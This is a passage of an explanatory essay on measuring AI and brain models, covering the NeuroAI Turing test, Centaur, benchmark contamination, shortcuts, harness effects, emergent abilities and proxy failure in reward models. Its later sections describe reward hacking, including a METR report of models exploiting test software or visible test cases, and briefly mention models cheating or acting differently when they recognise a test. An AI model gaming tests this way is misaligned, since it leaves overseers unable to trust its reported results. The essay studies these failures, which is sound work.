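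Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that prediction scores need a better standard of success. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people can't tell its behavior from a person's. The new test also compares internal activity. Researchers measure how much each animal's brain activity differs from the other animals', and how much the model's activity differs from each animal's. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of measurements, and if the differences between the model and the animals aren't systematically larger than those among the animals.

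This standard can show when a test has become too easy. On a widely used set of recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, the best networks predict an animal's neurons about 90 per cent as well as another animal's neurons do. Small differences between networks on this test probably matter little, and Feather and colleagues recommend moving to new tests. In part of the monkey frontal cortex, the best models are still far below the standard.

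With few animals, however, a poor model could pass the statistical part of the test. Three monkeys give only three distances between monkeys and three between the model and a monkey. Even if all the model's distances were larger than all those between monkeys, a standard two-sided rank test would give a p-value of 0.1, which is not significant. The second condition offers some protection, and Feather and colleagues agree that limited data can make the test too lenient.

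Feather and colleagues also reject the suggestion that prediction scores have become a worse measure because researchers chase them, as Goodhart's law would predict. The scores have often levelled off or fallen, and the largest gains have come from major advances in AI rather than from tricks. This is good evidence against widespread gaming, though it doesn't answer the problem that Avitan and Golan found. Feather and colleagues think controlled experiments fit within their framework, because researchers can choose what to compare. They doubt that such experiments are enough on their own, since each tests only a few conditions and real-world vision involves a vast number of variables.

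### Centaur

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues extended this approach from vision to human choices in general. They built their model, Centaur, by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all described in words. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and it also worked on some tasks not in its training data.

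*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes tests by two groups of critics who questioned what Centaur had learned. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the critics removed the instructions or left only the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the same button nine times will probably press it again, so a model could predict many choices without using any information about the task.

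Oh and Gobet tested this explanation more widely, using eight smaller models they had trained on the same data as Centaur. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained as they removed information. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so guessing between two options gives an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If a model has a loss of 0.53 with the full description and 0.55 without the instructions, it keeps (0.69 − 0.55)/(0.69 − 0.53), or about 88 per cent, of its advantage.

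| Information given to the models | Average share of advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full description | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Placeholders instead of what participants saw and the outcomes of their choices | −12% |
| Little more than earlier choices | −26% |

On average across the 27 experiments, earlier choices were therefore not enough for these models, although the critics' result did hold for two of the tasks they had studied. The negative numbers mean that the models did worse than guessing. A model that had only lost useful information could still have guessed, so the unfamiliar placeholders may also have misled the models. Training a separate model on earlier choices alone would be a fairer test of how much those choices can predict.

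Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in the odd-one-out task, where trials are independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. A simple habit of copying recent choices would not explain this difference.

The usual prediction score would have shown little difference between these models. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models' average losses ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. On 18 new experiments, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. With suitable training, a model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on the familiar experiments.

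Oh and Gobet don't regard models such as Centaur as theories of the mind, because the models don't specify how a person makes a choice. Oh and Gobet propose using them to estimate a noise ceiling, which is how well any model could predict people's choices given that people are inconsistent. If a psychologist's theory predicts choices on certain trials much less accurately than Centaur does, the theory probably doesn't account for some pattern in those trials. Researchers had already used a neural network in this way to find systematic errors in a theory of how people plan their moves in a board game.

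The estimate could still be too low. A model's score shows that choices are at least that predictable, but a better model might predict them more accurately. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that their training method may miss some patterns, and they trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

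## Benchmark scores for language models

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the percentage of its final answers that are correct. Companies publish such scores when they release a new model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that AI researchers mostly treat these scores as if they were abilities, so they credit a model that does well on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning.

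But a high score has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different test.

| Explanation of a high score | Test that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model has the ability | Any of the three changes below, if the score falls |
| It memorised the items | New items of the same kind, if the score holds |
| It uses a shortcut that works on most of the items | Items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, if the score holds |
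| The test set-up helped it | The same items with different software or instructions, if the score holds |

(A model may also cheat during a test, or behave differently because it recognises one.)

Suppose three models all score 90 per cent on a benchmark. The first can solve 90 per cent of problems of this kind. The second can solve only 60 per cent, but it has memorised the answers to three-quarters of the items, so it gets those right and 60 per cent of the rest. The third relies on a shortcut that gives the right answer nine times in ten. On new problems from the same source, the second model's score would fall to 60 per cent, but the first and third would still score 90. A benchmark can therefore be free of memorised answers and still not measure the ability to solve the problems.

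### Shortcuts in the data

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A program could get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but it would also wrongly conclude that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge."

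The standard data set for this task, MNLI, could hardly reveal the shortcut. Of its 392,702 training examples, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. On a test with the same mix, a program that got every contradicting example wrong and everything else right would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built a new test, HANS, in which this shortcut and two related ones gave the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the other half. They trained four programs on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best and scored 84.1 per cent on the standard test. On HANS, all four were almost always right where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, the programs mostly scored below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A program that always follows the shortcuts scores 50 per cent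 on HANS as a whole, the same as one that guesses, so the two halves have to be scored separately.

People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Online participants averaged 76 per cent on HANS, while a similar group in another study averaged 92 per cent on MNLI. But people did about equally well on both halves of HANS, with 75 and 77 per cent, so general difficulty can't explain why the programs did much better on one half than the other.

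The researchers then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data. Most of the programs now did very well on HANS, but BERT's score on the standard test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent.

Some of the improvement on HANS may have come from learning its sentence patterns. When the researchers left certain patterns out of the training data, BERT handled some of them well but failed on every passive sentence like the first example above. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining examples, which was to assume that a passive sentence never implies the sentence paired with it. Newer models have long since replaced these programs, and the results don't show that current models use the same shortcuts.

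### Memorised answers and faulty items

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This is called contamination, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that it can happen even when developers act in good faith. They add that a popular benchmark can lose its value without any contamination, because developers keep whatever techniques raise the score. This second problem is proxy failure. Accidental contamination is different because it can make a score unreliable even when nobody was trying to raise it.

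Benchmark designers can keep some items secret or generate new ones automatically. They can also include a unique string of characters, called a canary string, so that developers can find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Bean and colleagues would have liked GSM8K's designers to include a canary string and hold back some items, but they did neither. Other researchers found that models scored significantly lower on new problems of a similar kind, probably because of contamination. The new problems might instead have been harder, but researchers could check this with models trained before GSM8K came out, which should do equally well on both sets if the sets are equally difficult.

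Errors in a benchmark can also affect its scores. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026, described in The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

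The two faults make high scores especially hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that could fix every problem but had never seen the original solutions might therefore score as little as 84 per cent, while a less able model that remembered those solutions could pass the faulty tests. So a few extra points near the top of the scale may be better evidence that a model remembers the solutions than that it is more skilled.

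### The software around the model

Testers run a benchmark through a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and collects its answers. In long tasks, the harness may also manage which earlier information the model can still see. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

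The model was the same, so its ability can't explain the 37-point difference. The higher score may still matter more to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features. But the foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare Astra with other models, because if Astra had special software and its rival didn't, the comparison would attribute the harness's effect to the model. To find out how much the model and the harness each contribute, researchers would have to test several models with several harnesses. They might find that the special features help every model, or only the one they were designed for.

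Smaller differences in set-up also affect scores. GSM8K's designers gave their own model a calculator, so a later model tested without one faces a harder task on the same benchmark. Bean and colleagues also found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as computer code for data. A model that solves a problem but makes a formatting mistake can score zero, the same as a model that could not solve it.

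### How researchers design benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 expert reviewers examined those.

| What the reviewers found | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (among papers with a definition) | 47.8% |
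| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Scored answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to | 53.4% |

The lack of statistics matters because companies often advertise small differences. If two equally good models each answer 1,000 questions, get about 91 per cent right and make their mistakes independently, chance alone will put their scores at least 2 points apart about 12 per cent of the time. Such small gaps are common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores had bunched together.

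Bean and colleagues recommend that designers should:

- define what they want to measure, and measure its parts separately
- control for unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format
- choose items that represent the whole task
- explain the limits of any data they reuse
- prepare for contamination
- use statistical methods to compare models
- analyse the models' mistakes
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to

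Several other measurements could change how people interpret a benchmark score. If a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that doesn't allow calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still fail on the same problems with larger numbers. An analysis of a model's mistakes might show whether it reasons badly or just misreads the questions.

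The percentages in the review are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review recorded what designers did and reported, but a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never tried to show it. Almost every paper had some weakness, so finding one doesn't help much in deciding which benchmarks to distrust.

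### The dispute over emergent abilities

The choice of score can also affect how people think models develop. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They wrote that extrapolating from smaller models' performance could not predict such abilities.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden improvements come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and the answer counts only if all ten digits are right.

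| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit correct | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Whole answer correct | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

Each model is about 10 points better than the last on single digits, but the score for whole answers stays near zero at first and then shoots up. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would probably get none right, so it would seem to lack the ability entirely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which an underlying score z rises smoothly with a model's size s:

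z = a log s + b

If the benchmark records 1 when z is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, the result jumps from 0 to 1 even though z changes gradually.

Schaeffer's group replotted published results with continuous measures, and most of the curves became smooth, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). The group accepted that some real jumps might exist.

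Several replies report jumps in performance that remain after a change of measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions during training. It compared accuracy with two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. All three measures improved markedly only once the model's error in predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to other tasks where jumps remain, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* found that several continuous measures of small models' output changed abruptly at the same time.

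The survey also criticises how Schaeffer's group counted emergent abilities. They divided the total improvement by the median step from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the median step is 10 points and the ratio is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the group's cut-off even though the last model improved by 70 points. Other cut-offs had created jumps, but this one may have hidden some.

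These replies are good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement, but weaker evidence about what changed in the models. For example, a model may have to learn how multiple-choice questions work before it can use what it knows, and all its scores would then start to rise together. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes another explanation, by Lu and colleagues, that supposedly emergent abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Testing the same models without the examples would help check this.

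The better measure depends partly on its use. Someone who needs a ten-digit number can't do much with nine correct digits, so the sudden improvement is real for them. Accuracy on single digits is more useful for forecasting the next model's performance. If it reaches 95 per cent, whole-answer accuracy in the example would be about 60 per cent, which would be hard to guess from the earlier whole-answer scores.

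### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also make nearly perfect predictions without having learned the laws behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law both predict where a planet will go next, but Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits.

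In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of knowledge a neural network acquires. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions.

The researchers then used a test they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small data sets in which each answer depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities Newton's laws use. They trained the network briefly on each set and looked at its answers for other orbits.

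A prediction score compares each answer with the correct one. The probe instead tests whether the network tends to give similar answers for orbits that are similar under Newton's laws. It doesn't check answers against a single correct one because several ways of extending a small data set may be compatible with those laws. The network failed this test, often giving similar answers for orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities, and different answers for orbits that were nearly the same.

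In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict the force on each planet and used a computer search to find a formula that fitted its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

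The board game Othello shows more clearly what such networks may learn instead. After training on millions of games, the networks' top-ranked next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. For Othello, the probe measures how often a network gives the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and how often it gives different answers for different boards. A network that always gave the answer yes would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

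The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same type of network without training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not taught the transformer to use the board in new tasks. The trained networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. Choosing a legal move requires only information about which moves are allowed.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit experiment made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to learn. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. The network had to learn from the data which symbols stood for neighbouring intervals. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

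Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions they could see. If a network sees only the last two positions, it can use the approximation

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the only unknown, and for a given planet it is proportional to the force. When the network received two past positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100, they could read the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). With 100 positions, the network had apparently learned to fit a curve to the path, as Kepler did.

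The network given 100 past positions also made better predictions, because a long path reduces the effect of small errors. A researcher choosing between the networks by prediction score would therefore have picked Kepler's method over Newton's.

This reply shows that the original failure was not inevitable for transformers. It is less clear whether the network with two past positions had learned Newton's law in the sense Vafa's group meant. Even if the force can be read from a network's activity, the network might not use it in a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. Liu and colleagues also used the same gravitational strength in every simulation, so their network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. Applying the probe to their networks would be a better test of whether they learned the law.

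### Questions without a correct answer

People also ask language models questions that have no agreed answer, such as how much a cleaner river is worth to a family. Economists have long surveyed people on such questions, and judge the answers partly by whether they change as theory predicts. For example, support for a policy should fall as its cost rises.

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this method to six language models. They asked each model whether a household should vote for a tax that would pay for cleaner water, at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year. For a household with an income of $75,000, the models differed widely in how often they recommended voting for the $3,000 tax.

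| Model | Yes votes at $3,000 a year |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |

Haiku voted yes at every price for this household in the first round of tests. If Alexander and Kling had asked about only one low price, they couldn't have told whether the model had weighed the water's value against the cost or ignored the cost. When they asked for the highest acceptable tax instead, Haiku's median answers were between $575 and $1,650, which contradicted its yes votes even though the household in that version had a higher income.

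Another test compared the value of cleaning up a household's local area with the value of cleaning up a region about 25 times larger that included it. The larger cleanup should be worth at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o broke this rule in five of eight comparisons, while the two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, followed it in every scorable comparison.

A model that passes such tests gives coherent answers, but those answers may still be wrong. Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times those of people in the original survey, and Terra's about six times. Both could have passed by following a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant places. The failures also have more than one possible explanation. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling had not yet tested whether reversing the order would make Haiku's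 answers depend on the price.

Researchers can use the same idea when they do know the correct answer. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem shouldn't affect how a model solves it, but Kearns cites studies in which such changes shifted scores drastically. Scores could shift this way if a model had memorised the original wording, so changing the names is also an easy way to look for contamination.

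### Separating ability from size and error

Kearns tried to estimate abilities from many scores at once, using results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks. Social scientists already do this for people with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain a pattern of scores. Computer scientists often predict a model's scores from its size, which is the number of adjustable values it contains. Kearns combined the two approaches. In simplified form, his model is

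ability = weight × log(size) + other influences

adjusted score = importance of the ability for the task × ability + measurement error

The adjustment stretches the ends of the scale, because a score near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

A standard factor analysis found one dominant ability that explained 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared and rose with model size. Kearns considers this general ability a stand-in for size. In his own analysis, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But he got almost the same division when he adjusted the scores and left size out, so the adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split up the dominant factor. Larger models may also be better at most things, so an ability that rises with size could be real.

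To test his model, Kearns left out one set of tasks at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the highest scores on the missing set. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that summarises the scores without separating out measurement error. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single set of tasks. These results are weak evidence that Kearns's model predicts better, though separating ability from error is a sensible aim.

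### The case for simple scores

The same data give a good reason to keep using ordinary scores. Predicting performance on the missing tasks from size alone gave an error of 3.561, more than twice that of either method based on scores. In the existing method, a single weighted total of the scores accounted for at least 73 per cent of the variation between models. Someone choosing a model for many tasks, who can't test every candidate on all of them, could reasonably start with the models' overall scores.

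Models that did well on one set of tasks also tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Controlling for model size reduced this to 0.48, so size doesn't explain all of the agreement. The rest could come from general ability, shared training data, or skill with a common question format. The correlation ranged from 0.11 for two very different sets of tasks to 0.93 for two that both involved looking up details in a list. A score therefore predicts performance on similar tasks better than on different ones.

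Public benchmarks also let anyone repeat the test and compare rival companies' models on the same items. Kearns hopes that combining many benchmarks will cancel out their individual faults, but neither averaging nor replication can remove a fault they all share, such as memorised answers.

The original and retrained versions of BERT had nearly the same scores on the standard MNLI test, 84.1 and 84.4 per cent, which correctly suggested that a company sorting similar sentences would have gained almost nothing from the retrained one. But the test missed BERT's shortcuts, so a law firm that needed to know who had paid whom would have had to look at the HANS scores.

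## What happens when a machine learning system is trained on a proxy

The standard test would have missed BERT's shortcuts even if nobody had tried to raise the score. Other measures work well until someone trains a system on them. During training, a program scores the system's output, adjusts the system's internal values slightly to raise the score, and repeats this many times. If the score is a proxy, training strengthens whatever raises it, whether or not that also serves the target. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

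Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards every program that passes ten automatic tests. When people write the software, passing all ten tests is good evidence that a program works, because people rarely write programs that just store the ten expected answers. But such a program would also be rewarded, so once the model produces one by chance, training makes similar ones more common. Passing the same tests is then much weaker evidence that a program works.

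### Four types of proxy failure

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that optimising a proxy can make it diverge from its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose that a score is the sum of the target and an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and the same variance. Then

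expected target = score × (variance of target) / (variance of target + variance of error)

A case selected because it scored 3 has an expected target value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are luck. A company that tests many versions of a model and releases the top scorer should therefore expect the model's true quality to be lower than its score. But a case that scored 3 is likely to be better than one that scored 2, so picking the highest score is still the best choice.

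In extremal failure, the proxy and the target are related differently at extreme values, so picking the highest score can be a mistake. Suppose that a score equals the target exactly, except that in one case in a thousand an error adds 10 points. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, the overall correlation between score and target is about 0.95. Picking the top scorer out of 10 cases gives an average target value of 1.5, and picking from 100 cases gives 2.3. With 1,000 cases, the average falls to about 1.4, because the top score now usually comes from an error.

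Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy directly, which breaks its link with the target. People who know an answer tend to sound confident, so confidence is a clue that they are right. Training a model to sound confident doesn't give it knowledge, so its confidence is no longer a clue that it is right. The heart drugs in the CAST trial likewise suppressed extra heartbeats without making patients safer.

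Adversarial failure requires people or other agents with their own aims. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* takes its title from a case in Hanoi in 1902, when French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats, and later for rats' tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails in the city. Some residents also bred rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

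The four types can look alike, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing one from symptoms alone. Different checks can help separate them. If a top score was partly luck, measuring the same case again should give a lower score. Extremal failure may already be visible in old data, among the few cases with very high scores. An experiment that changes only the proxy can reveal causal failure, and hiding the measure from the people whose rewards depend on it should reduce adversarial failure in particular.

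### A general theory and its critics

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Yohan John and colleagues argue that all such cases have the same structure. A regulator has a goal, measures a proxy for it, and uses the proxy to reward or select agents. The proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when two conditions hold:

- the agents' scores have consequences for them
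- the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal, or serve the two unequally

A training process can find loopholes in a proxy without anyone looking for them. Similarly, the brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of value and strengthens the patterns of activity that lead to it. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the patterns that lead to drug use.

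Pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it fail. Some signals in nature are hard to fake. A proxy can also inflate but remain informative, as when every pupil's marks rise but the best pupils still have the highest. A regulator that faces competition also has a reason to replace a bad proxy. John and colleagues suggest that failure is more likely in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

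In one of the many commentaries the journal published with the theory, Jakob Kapeller and colleagues accept it but point out that many proxies mislead even when no feedback makes them worse. For example, scientific publishers have profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without payment. These profits would be a poor measure of the publishers' performance even if no publisher had ever tried to raise them. The theory doesn't cover uninformative measures like this one.

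Peter Nonacs objects that the peacock's tail is an accurate proxy if the goal is grandchildren. A peahen that chooses a showy mate may have less healthy sons, but those sons will attract more mates and give her more grandchildren. *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (Pernu, 2024) argues more generally that one system's failure is another's success, and that an addict's dopamine system is working as it should. Researchers therefore have to say what the target is before they can claim that a proxy has failed, but these objections don't refute the theory.

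Bruce Burns thinks rat tails might have worked reasonably well as a proxy if Hanoi's residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did. He suggests that the remedy may be to bring people's goals closer together rather than to find a better proxy. This is good advice for managing people, but his account explains less about machine learning, where a loophole can appear without any prior conflict of interest.

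A proxy can also be poor because people simplified it to make it easy to use. Higgins and Gillett (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, describe a trade-off between how easy a measure is to read and how faithful it is. Their example is a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Researchers nearly always add its 36 items into one score, although studies in several languages found that the items don't measure one ability well. *Building less-flawed metrics* also attributes the design of the h-index, a popular measure of scientists' influence, largely to the citation data available.

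In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) reply that the commentaries confirmed their main claim, that the various cases are one phenomenon. The commentaries did add convincing examples, but the commentaries by Kapeller's group and Nonacs also show that the theory covers fewer cases than its list of examples suggests.

### What happens to features the proxy leaves out

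Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a mathematical model in 2020 that shows how a proxy can fail even without noise or adversaries. Neth explains the model in *Against Proxy Optimization* and asks when maximising a proxy does harm.

In the model, the world has several features that people value, each with a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so the features cannot all be high at once. The proxy includes only some of them, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were any higher, lowering it would free resources for the features in the proxy.

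In Neth's example, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, so the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The table shows one possible path starting at x = 3 and y = 3.

| x (the proxy) | y (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
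| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, spare resources allow x to rise without any loss of y, and the true value improves. After that, the loss of y per unit of x gained keeps growing. In the final step, y falls by one unit while x rises by less than a tenth of a unit. The proxy improves at every step, so someone who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also stated a condition under which maximising a proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of true value. Neth objects that the condition guarantees large losses only if the omitted features can fall far enough. If x and y both start at 2, for instance, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25, because y can't go below zero. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, although a proxy can fail under those measures too.

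Neth proposes a simpler condition. Maximising the proxy will eventually do harm if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The condition holds at x = 3 and y = 3, where the true value is 6, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It doesn't hold at x = 2 and y = 2. It is plausible wherever the omitted features matter a lot and are currently in fairly good condition. To apply it, we only need to judge which states are better, not assign them exact values.

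The model can also show whether a better measure is worthwhile. The best possible state in the example is x = y = 3.32, with a value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy loses 2.4 compared with that state, and 1.75 compared with staying at the first starting point. If measuring beauty reduced the value by less than 2.4, it would be better to measure it and maximise the true value.

These results describe only where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. Neth considers several remedies. Changing the proxy at each stage can work in theory, but it requires measuring every feature at some point, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Stopping when things start to get worse is more practical, since it requires only a sense of whether the true value is rising or falling.

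### Reward models

People can't judge millions of answers, so companies that train language models often ask them to compare a limited number of pairs. The companies then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured what happens as this training continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have been expensive, so a large reward model, which they called the gold model, took the place of people. The experiment went as follows:

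1. The gold model chose the better answer in many pairs.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those choices.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which they had not used in the optimisation.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. For each answer, they compared its probability under the optimised model with its probability under the starting model. The average logarithm of this likelihood ratio, taken over the optimised model's answers, is called the KL divergence, and the distance d is its square root. The gain in gold reward, R, closely followed

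R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data. In their experiments the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives these values:

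| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers would thus be about as good as choosing from six, at several thousand times the cost.

The gold score rose further before declining when the proxy was larger or had been trained on more comparisons. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point did not give a higher gold score at the same distance, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early. Because the gold model was a substitute for human judges, the experiment shows how small reward models diverge from a large one, but not how far either diverges from human judgement.

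In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues reduced the decline by training several reward models and favouring answers that scored well on all of them. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that this helps but doesn't remove the problem, because the reward models can share errors. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

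Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of reward hacking in 2025. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the starting system's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must reduce the true reward below its starting level. This excludes measures that were uninformative from the beginning.

For mathematics and programming, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A pleasant tone can't change the result, but a model can still exploit gaps in an incomplete set of tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which leading models exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They treat these cases as examples, not as evidence of how often models do this.

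### When the model cheats on the test

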